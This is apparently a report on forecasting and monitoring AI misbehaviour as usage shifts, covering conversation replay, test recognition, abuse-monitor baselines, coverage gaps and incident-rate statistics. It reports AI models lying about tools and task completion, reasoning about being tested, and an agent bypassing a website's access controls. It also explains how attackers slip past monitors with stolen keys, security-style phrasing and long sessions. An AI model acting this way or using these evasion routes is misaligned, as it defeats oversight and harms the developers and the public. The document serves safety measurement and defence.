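Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

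This is further evidence that drift in ordinary chat has a moderate effect. WildChat's conversations were two to three years old and its users are unrepresentative, yet the average error rose by only about 40%. Replaying them also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at close to its actual rate, although nobody in 2023 could have encountered that behaviour.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task or lying about tools, as in the other categories. That figure can't refer to the ratio of predicted to real rates, because by that measure the average error for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, is only 3.6. Larger errors in the agent categories are still consistent with the age of the data.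 About 67% of the WildChat conversations in the sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were just a greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error on misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. The chain of thought matters more for some categories than others. Without it, Sheahan and Carroll's error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader who sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

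Public conversations allow comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97).

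Sheahan and Carroll are unsure what the agreement means. Responses to WildChat's ordinary requests may provide some evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as overconfidence. They also acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may rate other OpenAI models favorably. A different judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

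### Whether models take a replay for a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To see whether replays have this problem, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. It seemed to recognise the conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

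GPT-5.2's chain of thought contained more signs of suspicion in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour than in real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or oversee it in 62% to 76% of test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of test samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on both measures.

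These replays used GPT-5.2's own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that they don't sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecast, which did use an older model's conversations, is somewhat reassuring. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would reason explicitly about being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 2.2. Neither result rules out the possibility that a model recognises a replay without saying so in its reasoning.

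### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat. An agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, all of which may have changed since the original session. Recreating the original environment exactly is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent.

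Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff. They gave this simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same call, including any temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
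- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions of each turn and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The team had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a judge not used in the tuning might do better.

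A more useful check was whether the simulation reproduced known failure rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use, just about within the margin of error. The replay with GPT-5.5, then unreleased, predicted higher rates in most categories.

The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code, so it may underrepresent work that depends on other systems. The original session is also less useful for the simulation when the new model takes a very different approach. More capable models are more likely to do that, so the simulation may be least realistic for the models whose failures are hardest to predict.

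OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation. Its comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, described in the first section, used this method. To check the predicted rates, OpenAI would have to compare them with Astra's rates in real internal use. In December, *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation among OpenAI's current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

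All of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Anthropic also replayed real prompts before it released Mythos Preview internally, but only OpenAI appears to have published forecasts from a replay and then checked them against real use. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Such tests would at least show whether the WildChat results apply beyond OpenAI.

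### Adding assumed drift to the forecast

A simulation predicts how often the new model would fail if people kept asking for the same things. A developer can publish that forecast along with others that assume changes in use it thinks are plausible.

In the first section's example, replaying the old 95/5 mix with the new model gives a forecast of 1.475 failures per 10,000 requests, far below the real rate of 5.375 if people then move to the 75/25 mix. Reweighting the replayed conversations would correct the forecast, but the developer doesn't know before release that long tasks will reach 25% of use. It can instead calculate a forecast for several possible shares:

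| Assumed share of long tasks | Weight of each long task | Forecast per 10,000 | Standard error, random sample | Standard error, half long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no drift) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 15% | 3 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 5 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 8 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The standard errors are for a sample of 200,000 replayed conversations. A random sample of that size from the old traffic contains only 10,000 long tasks, with about 20 failures among them, so forecasts that rely on those tasks are much less certain. If the developer deliberately makes half of the sample long tasks and corrects for this when calculating the overall rate, the standard error at a 25% share of long tasks falls from 1.1 to 0.4. Williams and colleagues likewise suggest finding rare failures by oversampling the conversations most likely to produce them and then correcting for the bias.

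Real requests vary by degree, so a developer could have a model rate each old conversation for difficulty and autonomy, then multiply its weight by a fixed factor for every step up the scale. With a factor of 2 and a five-point scale, the hardest conversations would count 16 times as much as the easiest. Dividing all the weights by their average keeps the total the same. To choose a plausible factor, the developer can find, for each of its last few releases, the factor that best turns the mix of conversations before the release into the mix a few months later. The largest of these factors would give a reasonable high-drift forecast, provided the next model isn't a much bigger advance than the earlier ones.

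Reweighting earlier conversations can't account for jobs that nobody gave the old model. For these, the developer has to assume a failure rate or measure one with new test tasks. Suppose long tasks do rise from 5% to 25% of use, but the extra 20 points are longer jobs on which the new model fails 40 times per 10,000, twice its rate on the original long tasks. The overall rate is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.20 × 40, or about 9.4 per 10,000, so the developer's forecasts now range from 1.5 to 9.4.

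That range is wide almost entirely because of two assumptions. Unlike a single forecast of 1.5, it gives the developer reason to take two steps before release. The developer can test the model on the longer jobs to replace the assumed 40 with a measured rate. It can also cap how long the model works without approval, which would limit how many such jobs people can give it.

After release, the developer can find out which assumption was wrong. Suppose its main forecast was 5.4 per 10,000, based on a 25% share of long tasks, but the real share turns out to be 20% and the real rate 6.0. With the correct share and the same category rates, the forecast would have been 4.4. The wrong share therefore made the forecast 1.0 too high, while wrong category rates made it 1.6 too low. The two errors partly cancelled, so the forecast was only 0.6 too low. The developer should publish both errors, because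 at the next release they may both push the forecast in the same direction.

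## Adjusting abuse monitoring when ordinary requests change

A deployment simulation forecasts how often a model will misbehave, but it doesn't find the users who set out to do harm. Developers look for those users by monitoring real traffic. When ordinary requests change, a monitor may produce far more alerts even though abuse hasn't increased, or abuse may increase without triggering an alert.

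### From a message to a banned account

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a model that scores each message by how likely it is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and any message scoring above it triggers an alert. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), detection can lead to automated safeguards or human review. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a developer may have the system block the answer immediately.

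Other software looks for patterns across a whole account. One question about a software flaw is rarely suspicious, but an account that suddenly sends 50 times its usual traffic and probes hundreds of servers probably is. Reviewers read the alerts alongside the account's history and decide whether to ban the user. Their decisions can also become training examples for the next classifier.

A developer judges whether a week's alerts are unusual by comparing them with a monitoring baseline, the level of alerts or activity it treats as normal. It usually sets this baseline from past traffic, so the baseline reflects the usage mix at that time.

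### More alerts without more abuse

In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a week, 100 of them abusive. Its classifier catches 90 of those. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests and 2% of legitimate advanced security work, which looks much more like an attack. A new model then makes the service more useful to security engineers, and such work grows from 1% to 10% of traffic.

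| | Alert rate | Requests before | Alerts before | Requests after | Alerts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.1% | 990,000 | 990 | 900,000 | 900 |
| Legitimate security work | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Abusive requests | 90% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Total (rounded) | | 1,000,000 | 1,280 | 1,000,000 | 2,990 |

The share of alerts that are real is:

**Share of alerts that are real = abusive requests caught ÷ (abusive requests caught + false alarms)**

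The share of alerts that are actual abuse falls from 7% (90 of 1,280) to 3% (90 of 2,990). Neither the classifier nor the amount of abuse has changed, but an executive who measures abuse by the number of alerts would conclude that it had more than doubled.

A real doubling of abuse would also be harder to notice. It would add 90 alerts a week, which is 2.5 times the typical random variation in the old total (about 36 alerts) but only 1.6 times the variation in the new one (about 55).

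The reviewers now have 2.3 times as much work. The easiest response is to raise the threshold until the number of alerts is back to 1,280. How much more abuse then gets through depends on how well the scores separate abuse from security work. If the scores for each kind of request follow bell curves of equal width, the higher threshold catches 83 of the 100 abusive requests, so the number that get through rises from 10 to 17. If higher-scoring alerts are no more likely to be real than lower-scoring ones, the higher threshold discards real and false alerts in equal proportion. It then catches only about 39 abusive requests, and 61 get through. Attackers who phrase their requests like a security engineer's move the number that get through closer to 61.

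A second filter can use more context than the first, so it can reduce reviewers' work more selectively. Anthropic uses one to monitor its own staff's agents for misbehaviour by the model. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that this second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases also removed most of the true ones. A filter that cut the 2,900 false alarms in the example by the same factor and lost half of the real alerts would leave about 61 alerts. Nearly three-quarters of them would be real, but the system would miss 55 of the 100 abusive requests. The share of alerts that are real is therefore a poor target unless the developer also measures how much abuse the system misses.

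### Fixed, rolling and paired baselines

A fixed baseline is the level of alerts in one chosen period, such as the month after a launch. In the example, a fixed baseline of 1,280 would set off an alarm when security work grew, and the alarm would continue as long as the engineers stayed. Staff would probably start to ignore it and could then miss a real attack.

A rolling baseline, which is an average of recent weeks or months, would catch up with the engineers' work, and the alarm would stop. But it would also adjust to abuse that grows slowly. Suppose abuse grows by 8% a month, and an alarm sounds when confirmed cases exceed the average of the previous three months by 20%. Each month's count is only about 16% above that average, so the alarm never sounds, even though abuse is 2.5 times as high after a year and more than six times as high after two. With a fixed baseline and the same 20%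 margin, the alarm would sound in the third month.

A paired baseline compares the current level with both a fixed baseline and a rolling one. If the level exceeds both, something has changed suddenly. If it exceeds only the fixed baseline, growth has been slow, and someone has to find out whether legitimate work or abuse caused it.

| Baseline | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Sudden and slow growth | Abuse already present in the chosen period, and new abuse during a long false alarm |
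| Rolling | Sudden growth | Growth slow enough for the average to keep up |
| Paired | Both, and separates sudden from slow | Whether slow growth is abuse or legitimate work |

None of the three detects abuse that the classifier fails to flag.

Keeping a separate baseline for each category removes much of the problem. Legitimate security work triggers 20 alerts per 1,000 requests both before and after it grows, so an alarm based on that rate would not go off. But if legitimate security work and abuse both grow tenfold, the number of alerts per 1,000 security requests also stays the same, even though the number of abusive requests that get through rises from 10 to 100. The developer therefore needs to track the number of confirmed cases as well as the rate.

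Baselines for individual accounts also go out of date. Nonstop activity through the night used to look odd, but customers now run agents that work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose agents researched software flaws and collected documents while their owners were away. A monitor that checked only timing and volume would have trouble distinguishing the group's activity from a busy software company's.

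### How better models change the abuse itself

So far the example has kept abuse constant, but a more capable model may also attract people who want to misuse it. Anthropic's threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, has some direct evidence of this. A Russian-speaking criminal group that used to break into hotel-booking and financial systems turned to the AI industry. It attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Other groups steal and resell access to existing models, which suggests that criminals will pay for that access.

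However, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone extracts a model's answers to train another model. Every other case involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic notes that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks, so attackers may have had little reason to use it. Mythos Preview was also available only to selected partners, and Fable had been on sale for at most three months of the period. Attackers therefore had less opportunity to misuse these two models than the older ones, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

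The report is useful evidence of how attack methods have spread, but it can't establish how common misuse is because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. In November 2025, the company described how a suspected state-sponsored group carried out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. A monitoring team that focuses on accounts showing state-level skill would therefore have many more accounts to check.

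Each successful attack can also do more harm. In one case in the report, an attacker used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

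So a constant catch rate may no longer be good enough. In the example, 10 abusive requests get through. If each one now does five times as much harm, the developer could let only two through to keep total harm the same, which requires a catch rate of 98%. With the earlier bell curves, lowering the threshold that far would raise the number of alerts from 2,990 to about 19,300. The developer would therefore need a better classifier, or some other way to limit what a successful attacker can do.

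### Harm spread over a long session

As people delegate longer jobs, more of the evidence of an attack is in how its steps combine. The espionage group Anthropic describes had a lead agent divide reconnaissance among many others working in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions so that a later session could resume the campaign. Many of the steps, such as examining a program's code or listing the machines on a network, are also part of a security engineer's job.

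Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, each of which looks just like legitimate security work and has the same 2% chance of triggering an alert. If the chances are independent, 64% of such attacks will trigger at least one alert, but so will 64% of legitimate 50-step jobs. Reviewers can't use these alerts to tell the two apart, and they will get more of them as ordinary jobs get longer.

A monitor that reads the whole session can compare the steps with one another and with the user's stated purpose. It may detect, for example, that a supposed test of one company's defences has moved on to a second company. Developers commonly use another language model as the monitor, which reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

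That evidence is becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's tests of leading models before release. They call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. They are mainly concerned with agents that act against their instructions, whereas an abusive user's agent may be following instructions faithfully. Abuse monitoring may suffer less, because the user's messages are also evidence. But when the user gives one vague goal and the agent then works unsupervised for hours, the monitor has to rely on much the same evidence that Taylor and colleagues studied.

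An attacker who steals an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, can work under that customer's name. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' traffic. A sudden change in what an account does can still reveal a theft, but it is weaker evidence when a new model has just led thousands of honest customers to change what they do too.

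### Verified access for security and biology work

In a verified-access programme, the developer checks who applicants are and what they do, then gives those it approves a model or kind of help that it withholds from other users. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity worked this way. Such a programme allows useful work, and it can also separate much of the legitimate traffic that resembles an attack from the traffic of general users.

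Suppose 80% of the legitimate security work in the example moves into a programme with its own monitoring. The general service then produces 900 false alarms on ordinary requests and 400 on the remaining security work. With the 90 real alerts, the total is 1,390, of which 6.5% are real. That share is close to what it was before security work grew, and the developer hasn't had to raise the threshold.

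The programme's 80,000 requests would still produce 1,600 false alarms with the same classifier, but reviewers would know more about the customers. A reviewer who knows that a company has permission to test its own network can quickly clear an alert about that network and concentrate on requests about someone else's.

Verification is weaker evidence of good intentions than it may seem. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. Their records would have looked much like those of honest applicants. A record of payments for reporting security flaws doesn't prove much either, since one attacker in the report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 for such reports from companies that the attacker had also robbed and extorted.

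Monitoring biology requests is similarly difficult. WDBO, a news outlet, reports that someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, and scientists who study how viruses become dangerous may ask related questions. Checking a scientist's employer helps, but it doesn't show what the scientist will do with the answer.

A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Checks at sign-up don't show who is using an account six months later, so the developer should keep monitoring verified customers and periodically confirm that their work still matches what they applied to do. These periodic reviews also reveal honest changes in use, such as when a company that joined to scan its own software starts selling penetration testing.

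### Measuring what the monitor misses

Reviewers see only the requests that triggered an alert. A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate in each category by having reviewers label a random sample of that category's alerts. To find missed abuse, the developer has to look at requests that didn't trigger an alert.

Random audits work best when they sample within categories of requests. In the example, once security work has grown, 10 abusive requests get through each week among about 997,000 that trigger no alert. A random sample of 10,000 of those has about a 10% chance of including an abusive one. Suppose eight of the 10 are among the 98,000 or so security requests that trigger no alert. A sample of 10,000 from those security requests has a 58% chance of including at least one. The developer should still sample the other categories lightly, since attackers may move to one that nobody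 checks.

thezvi quotes figures that show how thin such sampling can be. In its monitoring of internal use, Anthropic checks a quarter of the prompts and outputs in which the most common coding agents might take a consequential action. It checks 0.2% of certain other traffic that shows signs of tool use, plus an additional 0.02% of everything, though it describes this last layer as inconsistent. After automatic filtering, people review about 50 cases a week. If the 0.02% layer were the only check on a harmful job made up of 100 requests, it would have about a 2% chance of sampling any of them. thezvi argues that a monitoring system should never leave any kind of traffic completely unchecked, however harmless it looks. That applies equally to monitoring customers, who can learn which kinds of request never lead to a ban.

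As with tests for rare failures, an audit that finds nothing isn't very reassuring. Even if reviewers found no abuse in 3,000 security requests, up to about 100 in every 100,000 could still be abusive.

Planted test cases measure the catch rate more efficiently. The developer writes requests it knows are abusive, sends them through the real system from test accounts, and counts how many trigger an alert and lead to the right decision. If the system catches 180 of 200, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%. If it caught 18 of 20, the rate would be the same but the interval would be about 68% to 99%, so each important category needs many test cases of its own.

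AISI used a similar check on a monitor that looked for cheating by models in its tests. After adjusting the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. It then treated its counts as lower bounds. A developer can go one step further and estimate the true amount of abuse:

**Estimated abusive requests = confirmed cases ÷ catch rate**

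In the example, dividing 90 confirmed cases by a 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 100 actual cases. After the developer raises the threshold, confirmed cases fall to 83. Planted cases would show that the catch rate has also fallen, to 83%, so the estimate stays at 100. Without planted cases, the fall in confirmed cases might look like a decline in abuse.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted cases resemble current attacks. Planting short, blunt requests from last year would produce a high catch rate even if this year's attackers spread their work over long sessions under stolen keys. The developer should base new cases on recent bans and on successful attempts by its own testers, because bans come only from attacks that it noticed. Some cases should span many sessions, and the set should cover every route by which people reach the model, including those that staff and contractors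 use.

### Traffic that no one monitors

An audit or a catch rate covers only the traffic that reaches the monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

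The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the lowest tier of attacker that Anthropic considers in this area. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

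Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content had both innocent and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

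That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weakest where an attacker would most likely have been. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer. A red-teamer's harmful questions would have looked like part of the job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, up to about 9% of the rest could have been concerning. The review's reliability also depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which could have been estimated by planting known harmful transcripts and counting how many it missed.

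In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had also bypassed the safeguards by exploiting a flaw to obtain an API key and using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes.

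The larger gap changed a published safety conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk as very low, but it did not count the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company now says the risk at that time was low rather than very low, and that the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

A developer can guard against gaps in monitoring by keeping a list of all the traffic its monitors don't cover. For each route to a model, the list should give the number of requests, which checks are turned off, who approved the exemption and when it expires. Blocking, logging and human review need separate entries, because someone can still investigate later if a route has logging but no blocking. The expiry date matters because an exemption that was reasonable for a few staff using a weak model may not be for thousands of people using a strong one.

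Such a list includes only the exemptions that someone knows about. To find the others, the developer can compare the number of requests its servers answered with the number each monitor scored. On the feedback platforms, the difference would have averaged about 12 million exchanges a month. A single test request about biological weapons, sent through a contractor's account in May 2025, could also have exposed the gap 11 months earlier, because it would not have been blocked or triggered an alert.

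## Comparing incident rates when usage has changed

Once a company has confirmed some incidents, it will want to know whether they are becoming more common and whether a new model causes fewer than the last one did. It can't tell from the number of incidents alone, because doubling the use of an unchanged model should roughly double them. Dividing by the amount of use, or exposure, removes that effect, but the company can reach opposite conclusions depending on which unit of exposure it chooses.

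### The same incidents in four units

Suppose a company detects 100 incidents in one quarter and 180 in a later quarter, after a better model has led people to delegate longer jobs.

| Unit of exposure | Earlier use | Later use | Earlier incidents per million | Later incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 50 million | 40 million | 2 | 4.5 |
| Users | 1 million | 1.2 million | 100 | 150 |
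| Tasks | 10 million | 20 million | 10 | 9 |
| Agent hours | 0.5 million | 2 million | 200 | 90 |

The incident rate per message more than doubled, while the rate per agent hour fell by more than half. Both figures are correct. They moved in opposite directions because people now send two messages per task instead of five, and the average task runs for six minutes instead of three.

The right unit for an incident rate depends on the claim being made. Incidents per user show how likely a customer is to run into trouble, so this rate correctly rises when customers use the model more, even if no single job has become riskier. Someone deciding whether to hand a job to an agent needs incidents per task, which also allow a comparison with a person doing the same job. Incidents per agent hour help a company decide how many reviewers to have on duty, but they measure improvement poorly, because a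 new model that does the same work with the same failures in half the time has twice the hourly rate. Incidents per message suit chat, where a single reply can do harm, better than they suit agents' work. The total number of incidents matters more than any rate to people outside the company, whom an agent may harm even if they never use it.

When comparing two models, it is usually best to divide incidents by the count that most closely tracks opportunities for failure. Mythos Preview mostly tried to get around restrictions when something had blocked its work. Attempts per blocked command would therefore be a fairer basis for comparing it with another model than attempts per completion, which also depend on how often staff give a model too few permissions.

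The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to make models break their rules, and the success rate differs greatly depending on whether it is calculated per attempt or per person. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% measures how often a typical attempt succeeds, while the 26% measures how many determined people eventually get through.

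Exposure should also leave out any use in which the company could not have detected an incident. Suppose a monitor covers 60% of traffic, but the company divides the incidents it detects by all traffic. If incidents are equally common in the unmonitored traffic, the measured rate will be 40% too low. When the company extends the monitor to 90% of traffic, the measured rate will rise by half, even if the model and its users haven't changed.

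### Standardised rates

Demographers faced a similar problem when they compared death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its people are less likely to die at every age. Their solution, direct standardisation, applies each country's death rates by age to the same reference population. For models, the reference is a usage mix:

**Standardised rate = sum over all categories of (reference share of use × category rate)**

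In the first section's example, the overall failure rate rose from 2.95 to 5.375 per 10,000 as use moved from a 95/5 mix of routine requests and long autonomous tasks to a 75/25 mix. Standardised to the old mix, the new model's rate is 1.475, half the old model's. The raw rate shows how often requests fail now, which is needed for staffing an incident team or estimating harm. The standardised rate shows whether the model has improved, provided that supervision and detection within each category have stayed the same. A company that publishes only the standardised rate could report a 50% improvement while its customers experience 82% more failures per request.

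The choice of reference doesn't affect that comparison because the new model is twice as good at both kinds of work, but it matters when improvement is uneven. Suppose instead that failures per 10,000 routine requests fall from 1 with the old model to 0.2 with the new one, while failures per 10,000 long tasks rise from 40 to 44.

| Reference mix | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
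| 95% routine, 5% long tasks | 2.95 | 2.39 | −19% |
| 75% routine, 25% long tasks | 10.75 | 11.15 | +4% |

The first mix suits a customer who uses the model mainly for chat, and the second suits one who runs many agents, so neither is correct for every customer. A company should therefore choose its reference mix before it sees the results, keep it for several releases, and also publish the incident rate for each category.

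Direct standardisation needs a reliable failure rate for the new model in every category, which is hard to get soon after release. Indirect standardisation needs only the new model's total. The analyst calculates how many incidents the old model would have had in the new model's work and compares that with how many there were:

**Incident ratio = incidents observed ÷ incidents expected at the old category rates**

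If the new model handles a million requests in the 75/25 mix, the old category rates predict 1,075 failures. About 538 occur, so the ratio of actual to predicted failures is 0.5. The method works even when nobody has sorted the new incidents into categories. However, each ratio reflects the mix of work that one model did, so two later models that both have a ratio of 0.5 aren't necessarily equally safe. One may have improved on chat and the other on agents' work.

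As with reweighting, the company has to report separately on jobs that the old model never did. Small incident counts are a problem whichever method the company uses. If one model has 10 incidents and the next has 15 with the same exposure, the rate has risen by half, but chance alone would produce at least that large a difference between two equally safe models 42% of the time.

### Severity weights

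A rate that counts every incident equally can fall while harm rises. The Decoder reports a warning from AISI that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. Severity weights allow for this by counting a serious incident as equivalent to several minor ones:

**Weighted rate = sum over severity levels of (number of incidents × weight) ÷ exposure**

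Suppose a company has 100 minor incidents and one severe incident per million tasks in the first year, then 60 minor and three severe in the second. The unweighted rate falls from 101 to 63. If a severe incident counts as much as 100 minor ones, the weighted rate rises from 200 to 360. If it counts as much as 10, the weighted rate falls from 110 to 90. The trend changes direction at a weight of 20, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the right weight is above or below that.

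A real collection of reports is just as sensitive to the choice of severity weights. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified complaints about agents from public posts and uses a language model to grade them. It rates 1,468 as negligible, 1,373 as minor, 618 as significant and 121 as severe, and leaves the rest unrated. Severe reports are only 3.4% of all reports, but they make up 62% of the weighted total if the four levels are weighted 0, 1, 10 and 100, and 27% if the weights are 0, 1, 3 and 10. The site also sorts reports by type of misbehaviour. Because one report can have several types, adding up the reports of each type would give 4,902 incidents, 36% more than the number of reports.

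High weights make a rate depend on very few events. In the example, severe incidents rose from one in the first year to three in the second. If each of the four had been equally likely to happen in either year, at least three would fall in the second year 31% of the time. The company should publish the number of incidents at each severity level next to any weighted rate, so readers can check how much of a trend comes from one or two cases.

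"Severity" can also mean either the damage done or how far the model overstepped. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades something closer to the second, sorting overreach and deception into four tiers by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the behaviour. The two measures can differ widely. OpenAI marked as critical a case in which an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, which a scale based on financial loss might rate as minor. A company should record both, because damage is the better basis for estimating present harm, while overreach may be a better warning of what a more capable model could do.

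### What zero incidents show

A company with no incidents still can't conclude that its incident rate is zero. Suppose each of n sessions has the same independent chance p of an incident. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

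**Upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model runs 300,000 sessions without an incident, the upper bound is 1 in 100,000.

That bound applies only to the mix of sessions in the record. Suppose 3,000 of the 300,000 sessions were long and autonomous. The upper bound for those alone is 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. While they make up 1% of use, even a rate that high would add only 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. But suppose they grow to 30% of use. In the worst case consistent with the record, all the risk lies in long sessions, so the overall upper bound becomes 0.3 × 1 in 1,000, or 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times higher than before even though no incidents have occurred.

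To get back to 1 in 100,000 with the new mix, the company would need about 90,000 long sessions without an incident. More short sessions would not help. Until then, the company could limit the number of long sessions or use tests to support a lower rate.

Imperfect detection weakens the bound too. If a monitor catches half of all incidents, the bound is 3 ÷ (300,000 × 0.5), or 1 in 50,000. Sessions may also fail together, so thousands that run the same customer's workflow provide much less evidence than thousands of unrelated jobs would.

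Seeing one incident in n sessions instead of none raises the 95% upper bound on the incident rate only from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. A company with one incident in 300,000 varied sessions therefore has much better evidence of a low rate than a company with none in 30,000.

### How researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers

Researchers who study driverless cars have already had to solve most of these problems. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the reasoning behind the rule of three. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

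Few fleets had driven that far, so later studies turned to less severe crashes, which are more common. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with a benchmark for human drivers. Even if there had been no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate that RAND used. But there were enough injury crashes to compare. The taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

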